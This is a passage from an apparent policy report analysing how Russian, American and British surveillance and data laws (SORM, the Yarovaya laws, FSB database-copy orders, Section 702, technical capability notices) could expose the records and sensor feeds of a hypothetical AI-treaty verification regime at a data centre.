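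SORM still records when a connection starts and ends, which site it goes to and how much data it carries. It can often distinguish a video call from a file transfer by traffic patterns. Leonid Yuldashev, one of the specialists who examined the archive, said that officers could link users by comparing such details.

The documents date from 2021 to 2024 and do not cover every version of the equipment. They are good evidence of what the largest supplier's system could do, but they do not show how often the FSB searches the stored traffic. They also do not rule out other routes to encrypted content, such as the FSB's separate power to demand encryption keys.

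The equipment can also leak data. A researcher named Evdokimov found subscribers' data on the open internet and traced it to surveillance equipment in providers' networks (Meduza, *suspicious sniffers*, 2019). An employee at one provider told him that MFI Soft had made the device. If a SORM server held treaty data, a similar leak could expose it to people with no connection to the Russian state.

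### From telephone companies to data centres

SORM began with telephones, but the duty to install it now extends to postal services, hosting providers, social networks, messaging services and freight forwarders. It also covers owners of "autonomous systems", which are networks that manage their own blocks of IP addresses. According to Meduza, these owners may include data centres, banks, universities, research institutes and large corporations such as Gazprom. Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law first put them under FSB oversight, and amendments in 2023 required them to keep records of how users interact with their systems.

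Recorded Future states that Russian law requires SORM equipment in all data centres. Under Meduza's narrower categories, a small data centre that served only its owner and used a telecoms company's addresses might have no SORM duty of its own, although the telecoms company's equipment would still copy its outside traffic. A site that rented 20,000 AI chips to customers would be much more likely to count as a hosting provider or to have its own addresses.

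Officials can also interpret the categories broadly. In 2025 the FSB told banks to install SORM by 2027. It argued that banks are "information dissemination organizers", like social networks, because customers can exchange messages on the banks' websites and apps (The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027* (2025)). A cloud company whose customer website has a messaging function might fall into the same category.

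A company that falls into several categories may not need separate equipment for each. Anton Nesterov, who researches internet surveillance, told Meduza that an extra software module would probably be enough. The FSB's regional office makes the final decision.

### The May 2026 order

On 22 May 2026 the Digital Development Ministry published order No. 1174 on SORM. According to Techno_Obzor's *СОРМ 2026*, the order specifies the technologies that companies must use to exchange data with the security services. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system to better track citizens* reports that the authorities also expanded the range of searchable data, which now includes passport details, tax numbers, usernames, web addresses, device identifiers and geographic coordinates.

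Meduza at first also reported an expansion, but changed its view after comparing the ministry's documents. It found that, under a 2018 order, telecoms operators were already sending the FSB the data that journalists had called new. For owners of autonomous systems, a government decree had set the list of data almost three years earlier, and a ministry cannot amend a government decree. Meduza concluded that the 2026 order gave these owners technical procedures they had lacked. A report published with the draft order in 2024 gives the same explanation.

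Meduza has better evidence on what companies must collect, since it checked the earlier rules. But the order could increase what the FSB receives. A company that had to supply data but had no agreed way to send it may have sent very little, and it must now build a system that returns results for the FSB's searches. Timofei Dubrovskikh, a researcher at the digital rights group RKS Global, told The Record that the new rules specify how companies must search, process and transmit data. He thinks SORM is mainly useful for connecting people, devices, accounts and locations, rather than for reading messages.

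### Penalties for staying unconnected

A July 2025 law sharply raised the fines for failing to install SORM equipment. A company can now be fined between 0.001% and 0.003% of its annual revenue, with a minimum of 1 million roubles, and its officials up to 500,000 roubles each. Even at the highest rate, only companies with annual revenue of more than 33 billion roubles would pay more than the minimum. For most firms, the fine is therefore probably smaller than the cost of the equipment, which The Record puts at up to millions of roubles.

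The threat to a company's licence is more serious. At present an applicant for a telecoms licence needs only an approved network plan that shows where SORM equipment is or will be. In November 2026 The Moscow Times' Russian service, citing *Izvestia*'s unnamed sources, reported that a ministry had proposed refusing licences to operators not yet connected to SORM. If this became law, every licensed internet provider available to a data centre might already have a working connection to the FSB.

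### Connecting the crypto exchanges

Russia's plans for cryptocurrency exchanges are an example of how it extends SORM to a new industry. In August 2026 the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported that the FSB wanted to connect exchanges and gaming platforms directly to SORM. By late October the central bank had published documents on a draft directive for the exchanges. Meduza's *How Russia's central bank plans to give the FSB access to crypto* describes the documents as detailed instructions for building the server side of a new SORM system. The server would have access to the exchange's databases and send the FSB information on request.

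Besides messages, the draft would give the FSB customers' identities and passport details, their wallet addresses, the value of each transaction and the IP addresses in login records. The FSB would also learn how customers got their cryptocurrency, for example by buying, mining or inheriting it. The authorities adapted SORM to the records that cryptocurrency companies keep, and they could do the same for companies that rent out AI chips.

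The main dispute is about private keys, the secret codes that authorise transactions. Many exchanges hold these keys for their customers, so an officer who obtained them could move customers' money as well as monitor it. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan pointed out that the central bank had rejected a proposal to prohibit the transfer of private keys through SORM. The bank replied that it had agreed its approach with "the authorized agency". The draft doesn't mention private keys, so the refusal doesn't prove that the FSB will ask for them.

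Treaty negotiators could meet a similar refusal. If the company running the data centre held the keys to its workload logs, and a rule gave SORM access to the company's databases without expressly excluding keys, the FSB would decide whether the logs stayed confidential.

### Roman Zakharov v. Russia

Russian law has required court approval for wiretaps since 1995, but SORM's basic design dates from the 1980s, when engineers at a KGB research institute developed it. Agentura.ru, a website that covers the Russian security services, traces the idea of outside approval to Andrei Bykov, a deputy director of the FSB. The services accepted court warrants but kept the KGB's method of unrestricted technical access, so officers were supposed to get a warrant but could use the equipment without one.

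Roman Zakharov complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this system left mobile phone users open to arbitrary surveillance. In December 2015 the court's Grand Chamber ruled unanimously that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence (Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*). Zakharov did not have to prove that anyone had intercepted his own calls. As Tobias Raab explains, people who suspected secret surveillance had no effective remedy in Russia, so the existence of the law was enough to interfere with their rights.

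In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights called a duty to show the operator an authorisation "one of the important safeguards against abuse". If an officer has to show a warrant, someone outside the service knows that it exists. Russian officers could generally intercept calls without showing one. Russia also banned logging interceptions, so an investigator who later suspected an unlawful interception would have no record to examine.

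An earlier case in Russia had shown that a legal victory might change little. A ministry order of 2000 told operators to allow interception only with a court's authorisation, but added that nobody had to tell them about interceptions or show them the authorisation. The Russian Supreme Court struck down the second provision that September, and the ministry repealed it a month later. In 2006 the ministry wrote that the repeal did not mean operators had to be shown the court's decision. In 2008 Moscow's city council discussed a proposal to require officers requesting subscriber information to show operators a court's authorisation. The FSB and the interior ministry replied that court decisions authorising interceptions were classified, and the proposal failed.

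In urgent cases, Russian officers could begin intercepting communications without a judge's approval and continue for 48 hours. The law did not require an immediate serious danger if the case concerned national, military, economic or ecological security. The judge could refuse to extend the interception, but could not rule on whether the case had been urgent or order officers to destroy the data they had already collected. At an AI data centre, 48 hours of readings could cover an entire training run.

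President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia's special services are "strictly controlled by the state and society". CSIS cites Supreme Court figures showing that Russian courts authorised almost 540,000 intercepts of phone and internet traffic in 2012. Officers evidently went to court very often, but the figure does not show how often they intercepted traffic without doing so. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Big Brother SORM mass surveillance system* quotes a more recent description of court approval as "completely formal".

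The judgment concerned mobile phones and the law as of 2015, and the European Convention on Human Rights stopped binding Russia in September 2022. The judgment still matters for treaty monitoring because the direct connection remains. A treaty that required a Russian court order for access to sensor data would have the weakness the European Court identified, unless someone outside the FSB could check that the order existed.

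### The data centre's network link

The verifier for the hypothetical data centre works abroad, so the sensor readings have to cross a Russian network. SORM equipment at the internet provider would copy them.

If the stream were unencrypted, the FSB could read every power and traffic measurement at the same time as the verifier. An officer could find the stream by filtering for the verifier's IP address, and earlier readings might still be in the store. Neither the company nor the verifier would receive notice. Copying the readings would not change them, so SORM alone would not let the FSB falsify the evidence. But officers helping to hide a forbidden training run could use SORM to see how the run looked to the verifier.

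Modern encryption would keep the measurements themselves from SORM. The FSB would still know that the site was reporting to the verifier, how often, and how much data it sent. How much this revealed would depend on the sensors' design. If they sent a message of the same size every second, the FSB would learn little except whether the feed was working. But engineers usually compress data to save capacity, and a steady power curve compresses into a smaller file than an irregular one. Changes in the size of the encrypted messages could then reveal when the site's activity changed. Compressed camera footage has the same weakness, because people moving in front of the racks produce more data than an empty room. The verifier could prevent this by padding every message to a fixed size.

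Padding the feed would not hide the site's other traffic. Through SORM, the FSB could see which customers connected to the data centre and when. A very large upload might suggest that someone was about to train a new model, and a sudden exchange of files with the verifier might show that inspectors had become suspicious. However, the constant traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, where the provider's equipment could not capture it. An unencrypted feed from treaty sensors would therefore give the FSB information that it could not otherwise collect through SORM.

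A company with its own SORM server would be more exposed. Owners of autonomous systems must supply data on paid services, payments and all user actions in their information systems, such as logins and orders. For a company that rents out AI chips, this could easily include who ordered how many chips and for how long. The FSB might therefore obtain most of a basic workload log from the company's ordering system, even if only the verifier could decrypt the official log. The customer names in the compute registry would be available in the same way. If SORM did not reach a database, the FSB could use its separate power to demand a copy.

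Russia could also have access to data from data centres in other countries that use its surveillance technology. Recorded Future found that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua had bought such technology from Russian SORM suppliers. It thinks Russia can probably gain access to these systems, but it infers this from the suppliers' links to Russian security services and does not document a case. If it is right, both Russian and Kazakh authorities could read an unencrypted sensor stream from a data centre in Kazakhstan.

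## Russian laws on stored data, encryption keys and data centres

SORM gives the FSB real-time access to networks. Other Russian laws cover what data companies must store afterwards, when they must help decrypt it, and which files the FSB can copy in full. The most important law for treaty records took effect in April 2026 and lets a senior FSB officer order a copy of an organisation's database without going to court. A law on a state register of data centres came into force the same year, and President Putin ordered private data centre owners to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state.

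### The Yarovaya laws

In June 2016 the Russian parliament passed a package of counterterrorism amendments known as the Yarovaya laws, after their main author, Irina Yarovaya. According to Richter, a media law scholar at Comenius University in Bratislava, the laws require telecoms and internet providers to keep their customers' text, voice, video and other messages in Russia for six months. Providers must also keep metadata, meaning records of who communicated, when and with whom. The required period was originally three years for telecoms companies and one year for internet companies.

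The one-year period has since grown. *TMT Legal Digest*, from the Russian law firm ALRUD, lists new storage periods for "information dissemination organizers", such as messaging services and social networks, among the changes of 2025. According to Ukrainian News' *Russia tightens control over Internet*, which quotes a Ukrainian government centre, such services have had to keep all users' messages for three years since 1 January 2026. The new period probably applies only to metadata, as the one-year period did. In 2026, both kinds of company apparently have to keep content for six months and metadata for three years.

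Human Rights Watch's *Russia Big Brother Law Harms Security Rights* (2016) objected that the laws would undermine cybersecurity as well as human rights. Companies complained mainly about the cost. Telecoms firms estimated in 2016 that complying would cost 5.2 trillion roubles, about a third of the national budget, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Few thought Russia could build a surveillance state*. Operators were supposed to expand their storage for internet traffic by 15% a year, but the authorities deferred this after the pandemic began, and sanctions later made equipment harder to buy. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told the newspaper that the system is still not fully built. The legal retention periods are therefore a poor guide to how much traffic a given provider actually stores.

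The storage duty means that a Russian internet provider may hold a copy of the hypothetical data centre's sensor feed long after the verifier has received it. Encrypting the feed with one key for years would be risky, because an FSB officer who eventually obtained the key could decrypt everything still in storage. Common internet protocols avoid this by using a temporary key for each connection and then deleting it, and a treaty feed should do the same. No comparable measure protects the metadata, so the provider's records could show for three years when the site contacted the verifier.

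### Telegram and the decryption duty

The Yarovaya laws also require information dissemination organizers to give the FSB whatever it needs to decode users' encrypted messages. In July 2017 the FSB demanded that the messaging service Telegram provide information to decode the messages of users of six phone numbers, whom it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying that these users had turned on "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, so it could not comply without building a backdoor that would weaken encryption for everyone.

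A Moscow court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, and in April 2018 another ordered internet providers to block it. Telegram had meanwhile challenged the FSB's procedure for demanding encryption keys, and lost in Russia's Supreme Court. The FSB argued that a key is not itself correspondence, so it is not covered by the constitutional rule that only a court may lift the secrecy of correspondence. If a treaty required a court order to read workload logs but did not mention their keys, the same argument could be used to demand the keys without a court order.

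The block worked badly because Telegram kept moving its traffic to new internet addresses, many owned by large American cloud companies. When the regulator blocked those addresses, it also disrupted many unrelated websites. Russia lifted the block in June 2020.

Meduza's *Putin signs legislation dramatically raising fines on tech companies* (2019) reports that fines for companies that repeatedly refuse to hand over decryption keys rose to between 2 and 6 million roubles, then about $31,000 to $93,000. A large foreign company can easily pay such sums and is more likely to worry about losing access to the market. In December 2024 the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, added WhatsApp and Skype to the register of services that must store users' data in Russia and give it to law enforcement. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia mulls blocking WhatsApp in 2025* (2024) quotes a Russian politician as saying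 that the authorities would see whether WhatsApp was "ready to cooperate" before blocking it. Telegram came under pressure again in February 2026, when Roskomnadzor confirmed "gradual restrictions" on the service and linked them to non-compliance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the 2017 demand at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024, the court found that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life. It objected to the storage of all users' communications, the security services' direct access to them without adequate safeguards, and the duty to decrypt. The court accepted Telegram's argument that a company without the keys to end-to-end encrypted messages can decrypt them only by weakening the system for all users,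 including those not under suspicion. It therefore held that the duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate.

The judgment is the clearest ruling by an international court against such a duty, but it has no practical force in Russia, where a law passed in June 2022 made the court's judgments unenforceable if they took effect after 15 March 2022. The court could hear the case because the events took place before the European Convention stopped binding Russia in September 2022.

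The decryption duty probably would not cover the hypothetical data centre's workload logs, because it concerns messages between users and a log is a company's record of its own work. But the FSB has already stretched the category of information dissemination organizers to include banks. If it stretched the category to include a data centre whose customer portal had a chat function, it could demand the keys to the chats. A company that kept all its keys in one system might find it hard to hand over only those keys.

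If a foreign verifier alone held the keys to the logs, it could refuse to hand them over, as Telegram did, but Russia could then cut the connection. Telegram kept working through two years of blocking by hiding among millions of other addresses, whereas a verifier's server would have a declared address that any Russian provider could block within minutes.

### Personal data

Russia's localization rule is narrower than China's because it covers only personal data, which the Personal Data Law defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. Since 2015, anyone collecting Russian citizens' personal data has had to record and store it in databases in Russia.

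Parliament reworded the localization rule with effect from 1 July 2025. *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025), by the Russian consultancy B1, compares the two versions. The old text required operators to use databases in Russia when collecting personal data. The new text prohibits using databases outside Russia for this purpose, and it no longer mentions operators, so it probably also binds contractors who process data for someone else. The accepted reading of the old rule let a company keep a second copy abroad once it had stored the data in Russia. B1 thinks the new wording may signal a stricter approach, but no official interpretation had appeared when it wrote.

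The table applies the definition to the records that a treaty would create.

| Record | Personal data | Not personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute registry | Names of contact persons, and of any owner or customer who is an individual | Company names, addresses, chip types and numbers |
| Sensor data | Camera footage in which staff are recognisable | Power draw and total network traffic |
| Workload log | Account names of the employees who submitted jobs | Job numbers, chip counts and running times |
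| Files for checking a log | Training data that mention identifiable people | Most training code |

The localization rule therefore applies to footage of a technician changing a cable but not to the measurements most useful for estimating a country's computing power. The verifier could avoid most of the difficulty by replacing employees' names with codes and blurring faces before any data left the building. But the company would still have the list that matches codes to names, and as long as anyone could use it to identify the employees, a cautious lawyer would still treat the coded log as personal data. Training data would be the hardest to clean, because a large collection of Russian web pages contains millions of names.

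A treaty could solve much of this. B1 notes that the 2025 amendment kept the old exceptions, including one for processing based on international agreements. If the treaty expressly provided for cameras and for logs with account names, the verifier could argue that the ban on foreign databases does not apply to them. A general promise to "cooperate in verification" would be a weaker basis for that argument.

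Russia has separate rules for sending personal data abroad, which it changed on 26 July 2026. *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026) explains that Russia used to recognise every party to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, as giving adequate protection. Roskomnadzor alone now decides which countries qualify. A company can start sending data to a country on Roskomnadzor's list as soon as it files a notice. For any other country, the company must wait ten business days and may go ahead only if Roskomnadzor does not object.

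The change has had no immediate effect, since all the parties to the convention are still on the list. Austria is a party, so a verification office in Vienna could receive technicians' names as soon as the company had filed its notice. The United States is not, so a transfer to an American agency would face the ten-day wait unless Roskomnadzor had listed the country separately. If Roskomnadzor later removed Austria, Kurbanov and Mikheeva think the company would probably have to suspend the transfer, file again and wait. That could leave the office without camera footage for two weeks, which is more than enough time for a forbidden training run. The regulator has not said whether a new list would affect transfers already under way.

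Records that contain no personal data can still fall under secrecy rules. In November 2026 the Justice Ministry registered an FSB order that extends a list of military and military-technical information. This information is not a state secret, but the FSB considers that it could harm the country's security if foreigners obtained it. The additions that the state news outlet Vesti (2026) describes concern people who sign contracts with the Defence Ministry, not chips. But the FSB's director can extend the list by order, and information about a data centre that rented chips to a weapons designer would be an obvious addition. Russia's personal data rules have no category as broad as China's "important data", so the legal barrier to exporting power readings currently looks lower in Russia than in China, though it could rise quickly.

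### The power to copy databases

Before 2026, the FSB had free access to the databases of state bodies. Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025) reports that law enforcement agencies generally needed a court decision to access other organisations' databases, except under special arrangements such as SORM. An amendment to the law on the FSB removed that requirement for copies of databases.

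Interfax, a Russian news agency, quotes the amendment as the security committee of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved it in December 2025. Legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill about how long weapon permits last, between the first and second readings. It works as follows:

1. The FSB may obtain, free of charge, a copy of all or part of a database that belongs to an organisation and contains information the service needs for its duties.

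2. The director of the FSB, a deputy director or the head of one of its territorial bodies signs the order. No judge takes part.

3. The FSB must destroy the copy once it has achieved the purpose for which it obtained it.

4. The copying should not interfere with the organisation's lawful business, and the FSB and its officials are answerable for unlawful use of the data.

In April 2026, *putin Has Turned the fsb into a State Within a State*, by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reported that the power had applied since 1 April and that the FSB needed no court order to use it. Ukraine is at war with Russia and its intelligence service is openly hostile, but the report agrees with the bill on these points. The procedure described above is from the committee's version of the bill, which parliament could still have changed before the final vote.

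The safeguards are weak. Requiring a senior officer's signature should stop junior officers from collecting databases out of curiosity, but everyone who can sign works for the service that wants the data. The FSB must destroy its copy once the purpose of collecting it has been achieved, but the FSB defines that purpose. If the purpose were to investigate one customer, the FSB might have to delete the copy within months, but if it were to protect the country's computing infrastructure, the FSB might never have to. Analysts could also still use what they had learned from the copy after it was destroyed.

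How the new power relates to SORM is less clear. Interfax describes SORM as a separate legal route, but the passage it quotes has no exception for databases already connected to SORM. An exception in the final law would make sense, since the FSB has little need to order a copy of a database that it can search from its own office. The exception would not keep treaty records confidential, because officers would search them through SORM instead. The new power adds most for systems that SORM does not reach, such as an internal file server with no link to customer accounts.

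### An order for the registry entry

The head of the FSB's regional office might want the hypothetical data centre's entry in the compute registry. If a Russian ministry kept the national registry, the regional head would not need the new power to get it, because the FSB has long had access to state databases. The ministry's copy would also contain the entries for every other data centre in the country.

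The company's customer database would be of more interest, because it would have the names behind the entry, as well as prices, payments, contact details and perhaps why each customer rented the company's chips. One signed order could cover the whole database, including fields that the officers had not thought to ask about. This makes the power better suited to bulk collection than a request under China's Intelligence Law.

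An order would also cover the encrypted workload logs, but the amendment, as Interfax quotes it, does not mention keys. A company that held the key would be unwise to rely on that omission, since it could hardly claim to have supplied a usable copy of the database if it withheld the key needed to read it.

Interfax does not mention any duty to keep an order secret or any right to disclose one. A company might therefore be free to inform the verifier, but doing so would be very risky if the FSB classified the order.

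### Would a treaty office be an "organisation"?

Interfax describes the power as covering "organizations located in Russia" and does not report a definition of that phrase. On an ordinary reading, it would include a Moscow office opened by the treaty's secretariat with its own copy of the registry. Russia's Tax Code supports this reading because it expressly counts international organisations and their Russian offices as "organisations", although that definition applies only to tax.

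An AI treaty could protect monitoring data better by giving its secretariat the same immunity as the UN. Under the 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, which Russia has joined, the UN's archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are. Under Russia's constitution, a treaty prevails over an ordinary law where the two conflict, so the secretariat would have strong legal grounds to refuse an FSB order. A foreign government agency's office could not rely on the UN model, but it might be able to work from its country's embassy, whose archives are inviolable under diplomatic law.

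Without such a clause, the secretariat would have to argue to the service that issued the order that parliament never meant "organisation" to include it. The clause should also specify who owns the sensor server in the data centre, because Interfax's text refers to databases "belonging to" organisations. If the server belongs to the local company, the FSB can order a copy from the company even if the Moscow office has immunity. If it belongs to the secretariat, the readings should count as the secretariat's documents even though they are in someone else's building. Immunity would not extend to the company's own customer database, which holds much of the same information.

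### The register of data centres

A Russian law that took effect on 1 March 2026 requires the Digital Development Ministry to keep a register of data centres. Putin signed it on 23 July 2025, after four years of discussion. *The law regulating the operations of data centres has been adopted* (2025), by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, explains that the law defines a data centre as a complex of buildings or premises with the utility systems needed to house equipment for storing or processing data. The law lets the government decide what each register entry contains, who can see it, and what technical and security requirements data centres must meet.

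Pepeliaev Group expects the register to give the state more effective control over how data centres operate and use their resources. The register is close to a compute registry, but the law defines a data centre by its building and utilities and does not mention chips. An entry with only the address and power supply would not show whether a site held 20,000 AI chips or ordinary servers. The government could add chip types and numbers by changing its own rules, without new legislation. A treaty could use the same register, which would save companies work and give the FSB ready access to the information collected.

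The law will also exempt operators that only run a data centre from needing a telecoms licence, once the related rules are in place. The proposal to refuse licences to companies without a SORM connection would then not affect these operators directly, though it would still affect their internet providers.

A company that rents out computing power has to join a second register, for hosting providers. *Новости законодательства* (2025), a Russian newsletter on legislation, reports that the Duma passed a law in December 2025 setting fines of 600,000 to 1 million roubles for providing computing power for internet-connected systems without being on the register. The fine for breaking the rules on working with investigation and surveillance agencies, such as the FSB, is 3 to 5 million roubles.

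### Reserving capacity for the state

On 2 November 2026 Putin signed a decree that gave owners of private data centres ten days to reserve 10% of their available space and capacity for state needs. According to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026), a special government commission decides when the state needs the reserve "to support the operation of information resources". The commission may also authorise the use of data centres abroad, with the FSB's consent. The decree does not mention AI training, and it looks like a wartime measure to keep important services running, because Ukrainian drones had struck data centres belonging to the Russian companies Yandex, Sber and VK in October.

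The Digital Development Ministry met on 6 November to discuss how to apply the decree. Meduza's *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect 'non-priority clients'* (2026) sets out the ministry's proposals. The reserve would go to services on the state's "white lists", which stay available when the authorities shut down mobile internet. An operator would have 24 hours to respond to a request and would have to disconnect other customers if it had no room. The ministry wants operators to rank their customers by priority in advance. According to unnamed sources, the state might impose temporary management on operators that fail to keep the reserve. The ministry said the measures were still being worked out. It calls them temporary but has set no end date.

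The government can see from the register where the data centres are, and the decree lets it claim part of their capacity. A treaty verifier would want the register, provided its entries were accurate, but the decree could make the verifier's work harder. The published accounts do not make clear whether "capacity" includes processors as well as floor space and electricity. If it does, the hypothetical site would have to set aside 2,000 of its 20,000 chips. Over 30 days, these chips could supply 1.44 million chip-hours, about five times what a forbidden training run needs. At half speed, they would finish such a run in about 12 days.

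The white-listed services are mostly ordinary websites and apps, and a verifier should be able to tell from their network traffic that they are not training a large model. But a government that wanted to cheat could present a training run as an urgent state workload and refuse, on security grounds, to let the company log it. The verifier would then have no explanation for 10% of the site's chip-hours. To prevent this, the treaty would have to cover state workloads on the same terms as commercial ones.

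The ranking of customers would also be sensitive, because it would show which tenants the company considers important and, by implication, which of them work for the state. The FSB could use the new power to order a copy of it, as it could with any other database.

Temporary management would be more serious. A state-appointed manager would take over the company's servers, staff and any keys it held, so the FSB could get the logs by asking the manager. The verifier's own keys would still be safe abroad, but the state being verified would control everything entrusted to the local company under the treaty.

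## Comparable powers in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain can also order companies to help their intelligence agencies in secret. Companies in both countries have challenged such orders before independent judges, and some have won. But many of the legal safeguards apply only to a country's own citizens or residents, so they would give less protection to a foreign government whose inspectors relied on the hypothetical data centre's records.

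### Section 702 and its targets

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on Americans because of their political views. The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers surveillance applications in secret. The government must normally show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

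Section 702, added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad who use American communications services. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules for choosing targets, limiting the use of Americans' data and searching what the agencies collect.

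2. The court checks the rules against the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It can approve them for up to a year or order changes.

3. The agencies choose individual targets without returning to the court. A target must be a non-American whom they reasonably believe to be abroad.

4. The government sends a directive to an "electronic communication service provider", which must help to collect the target's communications. The provider can ask the court to change or cancel the directive.

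The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net.

Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to American defence or foreign affairs, which would easily cover the emails of a rival government's AI inspectors. The government could not use Section 702 to target the American company running the data centre, or to target an inspector as a pretext for reading the company's messages. But it could target an inspector whose own communications it wanted, and collect the company's replies to that inspector. A foreign customer who rented chips from abroad could also be a target.

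### The 2024 change to "provider"

In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company did not have to comply with part of a directive, because the relevant services did not make it a "provider". An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, according to the government's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*. The published opinions conceal what the company does. NCJA's *privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, which summarises press reporting, describes it as a data centre service that did not itself let users send or receive messages.

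Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres. Marc Zwillinger, a data privacy lawyer, told The Washington Times (2024) that the wording added data centres and commercial landlords, and could include cleaning contractors with access to the equipment. In *Wyden Urges Senate to Reject Expansion of FISA 702 Surveillance* (2024), Senator Ron Wyden argued that the short list of exemptions showed how broad the wording was, because the government could compel anyone not on it. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, thinks the government chose broad wording to avoid revealing that the court case concerned a data centre.

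The government called the change technical. Attorney General Garland (2024) noted in a letter to Senate leaders that the rules on targets stayed the same. The Justice Department promised to use the new definition only for the type of service in the court case, give Congress a classified list of the "extremely small" number of companies involved, and report every six months on how it used the definition.

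The point about targets is correct, but Wyden's complaint was about who must help. He also noted that the promise did not bind even the administration that made it. The Senate Intelligence Committee said it would work to limit the definition in a later law (Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024)). Two years later, a bill to narrow the definition was still pending.

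The hypothetical company might have been a provider even before 2024, because the older definition covered anyone who offered computer storage or processing to the public. The amendment matters more for a company that supplies only a building, power and network connections to a single AI laboratory.

### Expiry without an end to collection

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 30 April (CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*) and then to 12 June (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026)). Congress failed to agree on a third extension, so the section lapsed.

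Collection continued because the law keeps existing court approvals and directives in force until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, the surveillance court approved the latest set on 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that the court can still order a provider to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Yahoo challenged a similar rule in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, and lost. The government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day (The Daily Beast's *Mystery Company Told NSA Spies*).

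In early December 2026, Congress was still debating renewal. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted it that year, while Wyden and other critics wanted major reforms first (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The main reform under discussion was a warrant requirement for searching the collected data for Americans' communications, which would not help a foreign inspector.

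If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March 2027. That requirement would protect an ordinary foreign customer of the data centre, whom the government could rarely show to be a foreign agent, but it would give much less protection to an inspector employed by a foreign government. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

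### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled a dispute over whether an American warrant could compel Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the resulting provisions of the U.S. Code (2018), a communications or cloud provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are abroad. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal order, and a provider can sometimes object that disclosure would break another country's law. The Act also lets approved foreign governments, including Britain's, send their own orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. If a treaty body in Vienna stored its compute registry with an American cloud company, an American court could order the company to produce it, but the company could not provide a readable copy if only the treaty body had the encryption keys.

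### Technical capability notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows a minister to give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to build or keep the technical means to carry out later surveillance warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. The authorities still need a separate warrant or other authorisation to read any file.

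The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and take account of its cost and technical feasibility. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The operator can ask for a review, but needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

The British definition of an operator is as broad as the American one. It includes anyone who controls a telecommunications system that is at least partly in Britain, and "communications" include signals between machines. A company that rented out AI chips over the internet would probably qualify as an operator. A foreign verifier that ran a network of sensors in a British data centre might also qualify, unless the treaty gave it immunity.

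### Apple's dispute with the Home Office

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted iCloud data of users anywhere in the world. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves Apple without the keys to most of a user's files. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. These changes did not meet the reported demand, which also covered users in other countries.

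Apple took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the existence of the case and the names of the parties secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and published a judgment confirming that Apple was suing over a technical capability notice. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought their own challenge. The tribunal planned a hearing for early 2026 on "assumed facts", which would let lawyers argue in public without the government confirming what it had ordered.

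American pressure also had an effect. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. Apple said it still could not offer the setting to new users in Britain.

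It is unclear whether the second notice remains in force in late 2026, because the Home Office neither confirms nor denies individual notices and Apple cannot speak freely about one. A treaty verifier could face the same uncertainty about a British data centre.

Apple moved Chinese users' encryption keys into China in 2018, whereas in Britain it withdrew a product and sued. British users still lost access to the stronger encryption, even though no court had publicly ruled that the government was entitled to their data.

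### The hypothetical data centre in each country

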